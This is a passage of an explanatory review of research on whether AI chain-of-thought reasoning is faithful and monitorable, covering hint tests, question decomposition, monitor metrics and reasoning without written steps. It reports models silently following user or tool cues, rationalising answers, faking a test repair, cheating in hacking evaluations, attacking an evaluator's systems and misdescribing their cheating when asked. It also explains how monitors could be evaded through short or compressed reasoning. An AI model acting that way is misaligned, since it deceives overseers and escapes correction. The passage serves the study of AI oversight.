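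The corruption test can also penalise a model for careful checking. Earlier experiments showed that models often correct mistakes that researchers plant in their reasoning. A model that writes "Wait, wasn't it 24%?" and returns to the right answer will get the same score as one that ignores its reasoning, even though the self-question helped it correct the mistake. Researchers have to read what the model wrote after the mistake to tell the two apart.

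A changed answer isn't proof of faithfulness either. In the variant of the Catalan procedure that adds ten to every number it writes, changing a number would ruin the result, but the numbers would still mislead a reader. Lanham and colleagues looked for such private codes by having another model paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy any information hidden in its exact wording, but accuracy hardly changed. They also replaced the reasoning with dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. This may not apply to newer models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts when its reasoning consisted only of repeated filler.

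Other researchers examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has already settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple predictors on models' internal activity before the models had written any reasoning. The predictors were as accurate at telling whether a model would use a hint as another model that read the full reasoning. But an outcome can be predictable even when work is still needed to produce it, just as a teacher may know which pupils will get a sum right before they do it.

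### Preferences that arrive through tools

In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message. Models that act as agents also read emails, web pages and stored notes, any of which could affect their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, which tests whether a model's reasoning mentions such influences. It has 5,000 prompts with cues and 100 without. The questions have no single correct answer, and one scenario involves a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

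Each cue reveals something about the user, such as whether they are liberal or conservative. An explicit cue summarises the preference, while an implicit one requires the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They inserted the tool call themselves, so the model hadn't chosen to look anything up.

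A judge model then decided whether the answer matched the user's preference and, without seeing the answer, whether the reasoning stated a decision to adapt to it. Merely mentioning the preference wasn't enough. Gema and colleagues combine the two judgments as follows:

silent adoption = share of answers that match the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

As a hypothetical example, if half of a model's answers match the cue and the decision to adopt it appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

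All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was explicit than when it was implicit, and more often when it was in the user's message than in a tool result. The difference between the user's message and the tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In every model, silent adoption was more common for tool results, by 3 to 21 points. Implicit cues were slightly harder to understand, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between explicit and implicit cues. After adjustment for how clear the models found each cue, they still stated the decision 13 or 14 points more often when the cue was explicit.

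Instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. Telling models to say where each relevant piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer reduced the difference in silent adoption between cues in the user's message and cues from tools in seven models, and increased it in four. In four of those seven, the difference shrank mainly because silent adoption became more common for cues in the user's message, which is no improvement. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

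Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high reduced silent adoption by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the kind of cue. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two settings.

FACE-Eval's absolute figures are hard to interpret. Each preference has two sides, and the prompts use both equally, so a model that ignored the cues but always picked a side would match them half the time. The actual rates, averaged across models, were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model had taken no firm position on the same question without a cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some answers may still match a cue by accident, and in those cases there was no decision to follow the cue that the reasoning could have mentioned.

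Accidental matches could also explain part of the difference between messages and tools. If tool results influence models less than messages do, a larger share of the matches will be accidental, and a smaller share will come with a stated decision. OLMo, which showed the largest difference, rarely followed cues from tools. The difference is more convincing in models that followed cues from both sources about equally often.

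The results also depend on the judge's standards. A second judge model found stated decisions more often in every model, though it agreed on the main comparisons. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reuses the test and counts a decision as stated only if the reasoning names the cue and says something like "so I'll lean toward". When uncertain, the judge must answer that the decision wasn't stated. Reasoning that discusses a user's politics at length may therefore count as not stating the decision, even though a human reader would easily guess that they influenced the answer.

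### Are hints too easy to follow?

Critics of hint tests point out that a model doesn't need written reasoning to follow a hint. If the prompt includes a professor's preference for A, the model can choose A in a single run. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 analyses, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. On this view, a low score on an ordinary hint test is weak evidence that the model's reasoning would be unfaithful on a calculation it can do only by writing it down.

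Suppose the hint gives the number of the correct option as the remainder when 4,817 × 23 is divided by 7. (The product is 110,791 and the remainder is 2.) A model that can't calculate this in a single forward pass has to write out some of the steps, so a reader will see it using the hint. A successor that is better at reasoning without a chain of thought might not need to write anything, so the same task may not force it to reveal its reasoning.

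Lanham and colleagues' results fit this criticism, since their model relied most on its reasoning for algebra, where it performed badly without it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern across languages. On knowledge questions, planting mistakes in the reasoning or paraphrasing it affected models more in languages with less available training text, likely because models are less able to recall answers directly in those languages. The pattern was much less consistent on reasoning tasks.

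One reply is that some of the influences an overseer cares about are as simple as a hint. An assistant doesn't need a long calculation to flatter its user or slant its advice towards the user's politics. If such influences seldom appear in the stated reasoning, that is a problem for oversight, however faithful the reasoning is on hard mathematics. FACE-Eval is therefore informative even though its cues are simple.

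Another reply is that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested for this with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini rationalised its answer in 13% of cases and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 7%. The rates for reasoning models were much lower, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The test can detect only rationalisations that produce a contradiction, so the true rates could be higher.

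Comparing two quantities is also easy, so those results don't answer the objection about necessity. But the same paper found that models sometimes used subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard maths problem look rigorously proved. Difficulty alone doesn't make reasoning faithful, because a model that can't solve a problem may guess an answer and then write an argument to support it.

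Meek and colleagues' results also complicate this account, because models scored lowest on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of their three sets of questions. But the score partly depends on how many of the listed factors the reasoning mentions, and a model that doesn't understand a question will leave some out. A question can also be hard because it requires an obscure fact, which takes few written steps to recall.

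As critics of the hint tests point out, a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of its reasoning false. But the tests do show that an overseer can't assume something had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. Stated reasoning is most trustworthy as evidence of how a model reached its answer when it contains intermediate results the model needed, and when changing those results changes the answer.

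The same distinction applies to self-questions. The answer to "What is 24% of 30%?" is a result the model can use in the next step, and researchers can test whether it does by changing that result. "Why did I choose A?" is a question about a cause, like the interviewers' question about the stockings, and a model can answer it plausibly without any access to the real cause. Sub-questions of the first kind look more promising for faithfulness. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models that answered them separately were the most likely to change their final answer when researchers corrupted the reasoning.

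## Whether sub-questions make a model's reasoning more faithful

Sub-questions could make a model's reasoning more faithful in two ways. Each answer gives the model a definite result, such as "1911", to use in the next step, so the model may rely more on what it has written. And if the model answers a sub-question without seeing the rest of the prompt, a misleading hint there can't influence the answer.

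Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested both ideas in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their experiment is still the most direct test of premise 3, that a model's self-questions help produce its answer. They used only one model, which shared a base model with Anthropic's Claude 1.3 from 2023, so the results are evidence about models of that time.

### One question in three formats

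One worked example in their prompts asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player who holds the NBA's scoring record. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in statements, such as "The record holder is LeBron James, his wife is Savannah Brinson, so the answer is Brinson."

A context is the text a model can use while it writes. When the model writes and answers all its sub-questions in one context, that text includes the original question, the options and every earlier answer. Here, the first sub-question is who holds the record, and the model answers "LeBron James". The second is what his wife's first name is, and the last is what Savannah James's maiden name is.

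With sub-questions in separate contexts, which the researchers call factored decomposition, the process is longer:

1. The model reads the original question and writes a list of sub-questions, leaving blanks for what it doesn't know yet, as in "Who is the wife of [answer 1]?"
2. A fresh copy of the model sees only the first sub-question and answers it.
3. The first copy fills in the blank, and another fresh copy answers "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" This repeats until no sub-questions remain.
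4. The model sees the original question again, with its options and all the sub-questions and answers, and picks an option.

The copy that gives the maiden name isn't given the information that the problem is about basketball or that Brinson is one of four options. If a user had added "I think the answer is James", that copy wouldn't have received that either.

The researchers tested each format on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, 1,200 in all. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning, while OpenBookQA covers elementary science and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

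### What the averages hide

In the table, truncation sensitivity is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. Corruption sensitivity is the percentage of answers that changed after a planted mistake. The last two rows give the separate results that make up the average effect of a biasing cue.

| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
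|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biasing cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| Cue: the answer to every worked example is A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Cue: the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Writing sub-questions in one context tripled corruption sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but it hardly changed truncation sensitivity. These results are compatible because the model can use what it learned in training when part of the reasoning is missing, but may treat a false statement in the reasoning as true.

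Almost all the difference in bias came from the test in which the user suggested a wrong answer and added that they were curious to hear what the model thought. When the model answered sub-questions in one context, this suggestion lowered its accuracy by 29.1 points. The drop was larger than with an ordinary chain of thought, and larger than the 16.6 points when the model wrote no reasoning. The researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion. Answering sub-questions in one context therefore made the answer depend more on the written steps but made the hidden bias worse. The bias fell only when separate copies of the model answered the sub-questions.

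Radhakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless rank sub-questions answered in one context as more faithful overall than an ordinary chain of thought. They put the measures on a common scale and average them, without claiming that any one measure matters most. An overseer worried about flattery would reverse the ranking.

### Is sensitivity to edits the same as faithfulness?

Some of the increase in sensitivity may come from the final prompt used with separate contexts, which said the sub-answers were "definitely correct" and instructed the model to defer to them entirely. A model that follows this instruction will change its answer when a sub-answer changes, even if it wouldn't otherwise have relied on the sub-answers. The instruction can't explain the jump from 9.6% to 28.7%, though, because the prompt for sub-questions in one context had no such instruction.

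Sub-questions may also make mistakes harder to correct, because a series of short questions and answers leaves less room to return to an earlier point. In one ordinary chain of thought, the researchers changed a step to claim that a full moon turns people into werewolves, and the model still concluded that nothing special happens. When they changed a sub-answer to say that spiders don't eat the pests on eggplants, the model concluded that spiders can't help eggplant farmers. The model clearly used the altered sub-answer, but it wasn't wrong to ignore the false claim about werewolves.

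The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Even with separate contexts, only about a third of the answers changed, so roughly half of these mistakes apparently had no effect on the answer.

The researchers changed the answers to the sub-questions but not the questions. Their results therefore support a limited form of premise 3, that the model's answers to its sub-questions helped produce its final answer. A format with short, separate statements might have had the same effect, but they didn't test one.

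Radhakrishnan and colleagues accept that nobody can check their measures against the model's true reasoning. They rely on several fairly independent kinds of evidence, and say that better tools for examining a model's internal computation could change their conclusions. This is a reasonable defence of the results for sub-questions answered in separate contexts, where all the measures agree, but it is weaker for sub-questions answered in one context, where the measures disagree.

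### Questions that share a context

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a way to make sense of this split. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and set three requirements for faithful reasoning:

- *Sufficiency:* H(A | C) is low, so someone who has read the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- *Completeness:* I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once you have the reasoning.
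- *Necessity:* changing C changes A.

Jia and colleagues point out that reasoning can be necessary and still omit important information from the prompt. This fits the results for sub-questions in one context.

However, reasoning could meet all three requirements and still conceal a user's influence. Suppose a user's suggestion leads the model to recall only facts that favour option B, and it then chooses B because of those facts. The answer follows from the reasoning, the prompt has no other effect on the answer, and different facts would have led to a different answer. But a reader wouldn't learn why the facts were one-sided.

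In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose 40 questions on which including a professor's supposed opinion in the prompt made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, they took a reasoning trace that gave the wrong answer without mentioning the professor, and pasted more and more of it into a prompt without the opinion. The more they pasted, the more likely the model was to give the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The opinion had apparently biased many small steps, each too slightly for the model to reject it when the opinion was absent.

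The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less common in the traces. Because a prompt can affect how often a model stops to check, the model's spontaneous checking questions are not an independent safeguard against a misleading prompt.

Self-ask also keeps the original question and all the follow-ups in one context. The 2023 evidence suggests it would make a model use its intermediate answers more but wouldn't protect it from a user's suggestion. Adding a search engine helps a little because the engine receives only the follow-up question, so the user's opinion can't influence the results unless the model has included it in that question. The model still has the opinion in its context when it processes the results.

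Reasoning steps that share a context may still draw on only part of it. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) tested reasoning in which each step explicitly lists its inputs, and found that most steps depended only on those inputs. A model may therefore keep steps separate when the format is strict enough, but the questions in a reasoning model's trace have no such format.

### What separate contexts can and can't fix

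Separate contexts made the 2023 model less biased, but a user's wrong suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, and the reasoning still didn't mention the suggestion. Reducing the bias is useful to an overseer, but it didn't make the model report the bias that remained.

Another test shows why less bias isn't always evidence of more faithful reasoning. Users introduced themselves and their views, then asked about philosophy, politics or research on language technology. A model that ignored these views would disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with an ordinary chain of thought, 5.2% with sub-questions in one context and 14.7% with sub-questions in separate contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this increase as a gain in faithfulness. The model often reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear, and with separate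 contexts it probably failed to write sub-questions that conveyed the user's views.

Sub-questions can also carry bias into the separate contexts. The researchers expected isolation to help only if the sub-questions didn't contain the biasing information. One of their examples shows that the choice of sub-questions can matter even when no user has suggested an answer. The question was when you should watch out for vampires, and the truthful option was that vampires aren't real. The model asked when vampires are active according to folklore and whether the phase of the moon affects them, then chose "in dark places". Neither sub-question indicated that the original question was about real life, and the copies that answered them had no other context.

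There is separate evidence that isolation helps when a model asks questions to check its own draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Meta's Llama 65B write a draft, ask itself questions about the facts in it, answer them and revise the draft. For example, if the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model would ask, "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The table shows how results depended on what the model could see when it answered the questions.

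| What the model could see when answering | Biographies, factual accuracy score | Lists from Wikipedia categories, correct entries | Lists of people by profession and birthplace, correct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking questions | 55.9 | 12% | 17% |
| The draft and all the questions | 60.8 | 15% | 29% |
| All the questions, but not the draft | Not tested | 21% | 36% |
| One question at a time | 63.7 | 22% | 32% |

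Hiding the draft from the model helped, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes when it can see them. Hiding the other questions while it answered each one made less difference. The two list tasks had only 55 and 56 questions, so small differences in the results could be due to chance.

The wording of a question affected accuracy even when the model answered it in a new context, without seeing its draft. With yes/no questions that contained the claim being checked, 19% of the entries in the Wikipedia lists were correct, compared with 22% for open questions. In a few examples with ChatGPT, Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that the model tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's mistake in the new context. These experiments measured accuracy, so they support isolation as a remedy for bias but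 don't show that it makes reasoning more faithful.

Answering sub-questions in isolation also makes models less accurate. In the 2023 experiment, it raised the error rate from 14.0% with an ordinary chain of thought to 18.2%. On elementary science questions, the model got 85.7% right with separate contexts and 88.0% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. Sometimes it wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer and asked much the same question again. GPT-5.1 also lost accuracy on hard multi-hop questions when it had to answer sub-questions in isolation, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

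Radhakrishnan and colleagues reply that they don't know whether better methods would remove this trade-off, and suggest that training models to answer by decomposition might improve both accuracy and faithfulness. But part of the trade-off may be hard to avoid, because hiding a user's mistaken guess from a copy of the model also hides any helpful correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar problem inside models, where an intervention that made them less likely to adopt a user's false claim also made them respond less to corrections from reliable sources.

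Developers already use separate contexts for other reasons. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how the coding tool Claude Code can delegate a task to a subagent, an assistant with its own context, to keep irrelevant text from filling the main conversation. A subagent can't read a user's opinion in the main conversation, but the main model could still include it in the subagent's instructions.

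### Newer models and the missing experiment

No published study seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison on a reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests the faithfulness of reasoning models, cites the result as earlier work. The closest recent studies each cover only part of the question.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They tried two new prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to classify 100 reviews as positive or negative. When they asked it to break down the indicators of sentiment one by one, deleting a sentence changed the answer 20.6% of the time instead of 11.9%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. This resembles the trade-off in the 2023 experiment. When they asked it to explain why each step was necessary, the rate was only slightly higher than with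 the standard prompt (15.4% compared with 14.1%).

They also report that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini depended heavily on its reasoning steps, since deleting one changed 88.3% of its answers about whether reviews were positive or negative. That figure is hard to trust. When o4-mini had only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time, although guessing would match about half the time, so many of its responses were probably not usable answers.

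Other researchers have trained models to write sub-questions, but mainly to improve accuracy. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, used reinforcement learning on a small model that answers questions about images. The model earned a reward only if it wrote at least one sub-question with an answer and got the final answer right. It scored 52.2% on questions about photographs, compared with 51.6% for a model trained to answer directly, a difference of three questions out of 500. When the self-questioning model had to answer directly, it scored 47.8%. This suggests it was using its sub-questions, although the change of format could also have lowered its score. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for sub-questions that help another model reach the right answer. Neither reward depends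 on whether the reasoning discloses what influenced it.

Jia and colleagues trained for faithfulness without using sub-questions. In one of their methods, only the chain-of-thought tokens directly affect the training updates. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on maths problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but in about 90% of those cases its reasoning mentioned the hint at least implicitly. With ordinary training, such mentions became rarer as training went on. This is almost the reverse of the 2023 result, in which separate contexts reduced a suggestion's influence but left the remaining influence hidden. Nobody appears to have combined the two approaches.

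The missing experiment would give a reasoning model the same problems in four formats: free reasoning, steps written as statements, the same steps written as sub-questions in one context, and sub-questions answered by separate copies of the model. The problems would have to be too hard for the model to solve without writing anything. All four formats would need the same number of tokens and the same final prompt, with no instruction to defer to the sub-answers.

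To find out where bias enters, the experimenters could show a user's wrong suggestion only to the copy that writes the sub-questions, only to the copies that answer them, or only to the copy that makes the final choice. They would record whether the suggestion changed the answer and whether the reasoning mentioned it.

Spontaneous questions need a different test, because inserting "Is that right?" by hand may not have the same effect as the model writing it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts, questions and similar thoughts into traces about blackmail. Handwritten sentences changed the outcome much less than sentences the model had generated at that point. Experimenters could instead sample many continuations from the same point and compare those in which the model asks a question with those in which it states the same doubt.

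## Whether written self-questioning makes a model easier to monitor

An overseer can catch a model misbehaving without knowing its true reasons. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, calls a system monitorable if an overseer can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning can help with both even when it is unfaithful.

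Written reasoning can help a monitor even when it misstates why the model acted. Suppose a coding agent tries several times to repair a program that fails a test, then writes, "This test looks out of date, so I'll just return the value it expects." The remark about the test may be an excuse, since the agent had no complaint about the test until its repairs failed. But anyone who reads the whole sentence can see that the agent is faking the repair. Accurate reasoning can still be useless to a monitor if it leaves out what the agent did wrong. For example, an agent might open a forbidden file without comment and then truthfully describe how it did the rest of the task.

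A low score on a hint test therefore doesn't show that a model would be hard to monitor. Reasoning that omits a hint, such as a professor's opinion, may still make it obvious that an agent is deleting files it should have left alone.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use models as monitors (METR, 2026). It suggests that measuring how well these monitors perform could show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. Some monitors read only the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs. Others also read its reasoning, which is useful if it helps them catch more problems.

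### Does a model have to write its steps down?

Korbak and colleagues hope that overseers can find signs in a chain of thought that a model intends to misbehave. One reason for optimism, which Emmons and colleagues also developed in 2025, is that a model sometimes can't succeed without writing. The argument has four steps:

1. Serious misconduct, such as sabotaging a long project, takes many consecutive steps of reasoning.
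2. A model can't complete that many steps in a single run, so it has to write down intermediate results.
3. It writes them in words that have their normal meaning.
4. A monitor receives the text and recognises the misconduct in it.

Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that does the computation from reasoning that only justifies an answer. A model can leave an inconvenient fact out of a justification without affecting its answer, but if it leaves out a result the computation needs, it has to reach the answer without that result.

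OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can do long reasoning in secret. Researchers gave models a software task and a private maths problem, and told them to solve the maths problem without a monitor detecting it. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that it would need to write out its reasoning. Neither Astra nor the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Sol almost always failed some problems that it usually solved when they were its main task. Astra solved those, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time.

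OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This supports the argument from necessity, but the monitor's task was unusually easy because it was looking for any irrelevant maths, which stands out in the middle of software work. Planning to weaken a security check could look much like planning to improve one. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A model may therefore write down all the reasoning it needs and still get past the monitor.

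The words may also be hard to follow, as in condensed inner speech. OpenAI reports that UK AISI, which tested Astra before its release, found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. AISI could still follow most of it, and expected some of the odd phrases to make sense to a reader who knew the context. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible late in long tasks.

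Outside overseers may not receive the text. The Institute used the same interface as ordinary users, which provided summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

The weakest step is the claim that misconduct takes a lot of reasoning, because much of it is easy. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into simulated systems, within set rules. AISI used a monitor model to find cheating, which it defined as breaking a rule or going beyond the scope of the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to.

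The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning before the action that broke the rules. Looking up a solution takes little more than a decision and a search, so the model may not have needed to work anything out in writing. In another case, a configuration error made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

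In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki makes a narrower claim that these examples don't contradict. Pachocki accepts that a model may not write down harmful tendencies that don't depend on its chain of thought, but argues that an overseer who reads the reasoning can monitor whatever extra ability the reasoning provides. If so, how much misconduct can stay hidden depends on how much a model can do without writing.

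### Measuring how much a monitor can tell

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to measure monitorability across many kinds of task, using three types of test.

| Type of test | What researchers do | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt or setting in a way that affects the model | Whether the change affected the answer | Adding a hint to a question |
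| Process | Set a problem that has more than one route to the answer | Which route the model took | A sum that a model could calculate or look up |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose output shows whether the model did a certain thing | Whether it did that thing | A coding test that no honest program can pass |

They score the results with a metric called g-mean². In its simplest form, it is:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

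Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks. A monitor that catches 80 of the 100 and clears 810 of the other 900 scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flagged every task or none would score 0, even though flagging none would be right 90% of the time.

A monitor with a good score can still be impractical when misconduct is rare. If an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million tasks, the same monitor would catch 80 of them and raise 99,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. Companies can have a second, more thorough monitor check the alerts, but it will need good evidence, and the agent's reasoning is an obvious place to look for it.

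Some apparent effects in intervention tests are accidental, like the accidental switches in hint tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their test sets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a new way to filter out questions dominated by this noise. The filter uses cross-fitting, which generally means choosing the questions with one part of the data and measuring the effect with another.

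In practical settings, monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those with access only to actions. Guan and colleagues describe leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. They also found that reinforcement learning hadn't materially reduced monitorability in the training runs they examined, though those runs predated Astra.

Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Developers could therefore make a system easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons long enough to reach the same level of ability, though this would cost more to run. A weak monitor also did better at monitoring a strong agent when it had more computation for its own reasoning, and it gained more from the extra computation if it could read the agent's chain of thought.

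Self-questions make a trace longer, but the extra text helps a monitor only if it contains something about what the model is doing. An exchange such as "Is that right? Yes, that's right" reveals nothing, and most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted in maths solutions simply confirmed an answer. Still, a model that reasons for longer before deleting a file has more opportunities to mention why.

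### Questions from an overseer

Guan and colleagues also improved monitorability by asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning the models wrote in response. For example, an overseer might ask the coding agent why its program returns a fixed value. The monitor can then compare what the agent wrote during the task with what it writes in response to the question.

Questioning by an overseer after a task differs from self-questioning, although in both cases a model answers a question about its own work. The overseer chooses the subject, and so can ask about something the trace left out, which the model may never raise by itself. A self-question can change what the model does next, whereas a question after the task comes too late to prevent a bad action, though it may help someone reverse it.

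Answers given afterwards are also less direct evidence. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could say which stockings they had chosen but not what had influenced their choice. A model can read everything it wrote and recompute much of what happened inside it at the time, but it may still give the most plausible-sounding explanation. The question can also reveal to the model that somebody is suspicious.

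UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited in its hacking tasks. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that the models may have misunderstood the rules in some of these cases. It concludes that neither asking models nor reading their chains of thought is enough to detect cheating reliably.

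These results are compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding. If the only aim is to get a confession, the answer "I looked up the solution, which the rules permit" is a failure, but a monitor that has the rules could still use it to identify what happened. Follow-up questions may therefore work better for gathering evidence than for testing honesty. Overseers would still need another source of evidence when a model doesn't mention the action at all.

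### How much a model can do without writing

The argument from necessity gets weaker as models get better at solving problems without a written chain of thought (CoT). Researchers often express this no-CoT ability as a time horizon. They collect problems with estimates of how long each would take a person, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the problems are, not how long the model takes.

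In September 2026, UK AISI measured Astra's time horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute had limited time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. The Institute's estimate published in December was about 40 minutes of a strong student's time, compared with at most about 6 for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

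*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test in September that covered logic, science, programming and puzzles as well as maths. The post puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

| Estimate | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, September, in OpenAI's system card | Competition maths | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
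| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* | 37 sets of mixed tasks | Probably 15–40 minutes | 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) |
| UK AISI, December, as reported by 凤凰网科技 | Maths | About 40 minutes | At most about 6 minutes |

Three estimates of the same order are strong evidence of a large improvement, but its exact size is uncertain. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the post's task sets, which left too few hard problems to show the limit of its ability. The best estimate from the real short-answer tasks alone was 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was unrealistic, so they added ten imaginary task sets, each containing problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. That lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes.

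A horizon of this kind also refers to a 50% success rate, which is too unreliable for many purposes. The post's adjusted curve is roughly:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

Here t is the number of minutes a person would need, and the success rate excludes lucky guesses. On the curve, Astra's success rate is 50% for tasks of 18.7 minutes and about 34% for tasks of an hour, and it reaches 80% only for tasks of about a minute and a half. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of competition maths problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and followed chains of ten lookups without a mistake, but on sudoku it improved only from 25% to 31%.

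Progress was nevertheless much faster than the researchers had expected. They had predicted from data up to April 2026 that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

One reader of the post objected that a person needs far less than 15 minutes to consider doing something harmful and think of a way to start. Another thought that even an hour wasn't enough for real long-term planning against competent safeguards. The design of ordinary Transformers gives the second view some support, since a model can't simply join many unwritten periods of thought into a long one. This limit matters less for short harmful acts, which don't need a long plan.

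In the same post, adding filler to the prompt, in this case the numbers from 1 to 500, also raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12.4 percentage points. A stock self-question could help in the same way, by giving the model room for more calculation, but a monitor reading "Let me check that again" would learn nothing about that calculation.

### Recurrent depth

Developers can also change a model's design to let it do more unwritten reasoning. With recurrent depth, also called looping, the model runs some of its layers several times, instead of once, before it produces each token.

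Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times. Each token then takes 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 sequential steps instead of 60, so the model can do more computation before it has to write the next token. The loop can also return a late result to an earlier layer as a list of numbers instead of a written token, and a monitor can't read those numbers like a sentence.

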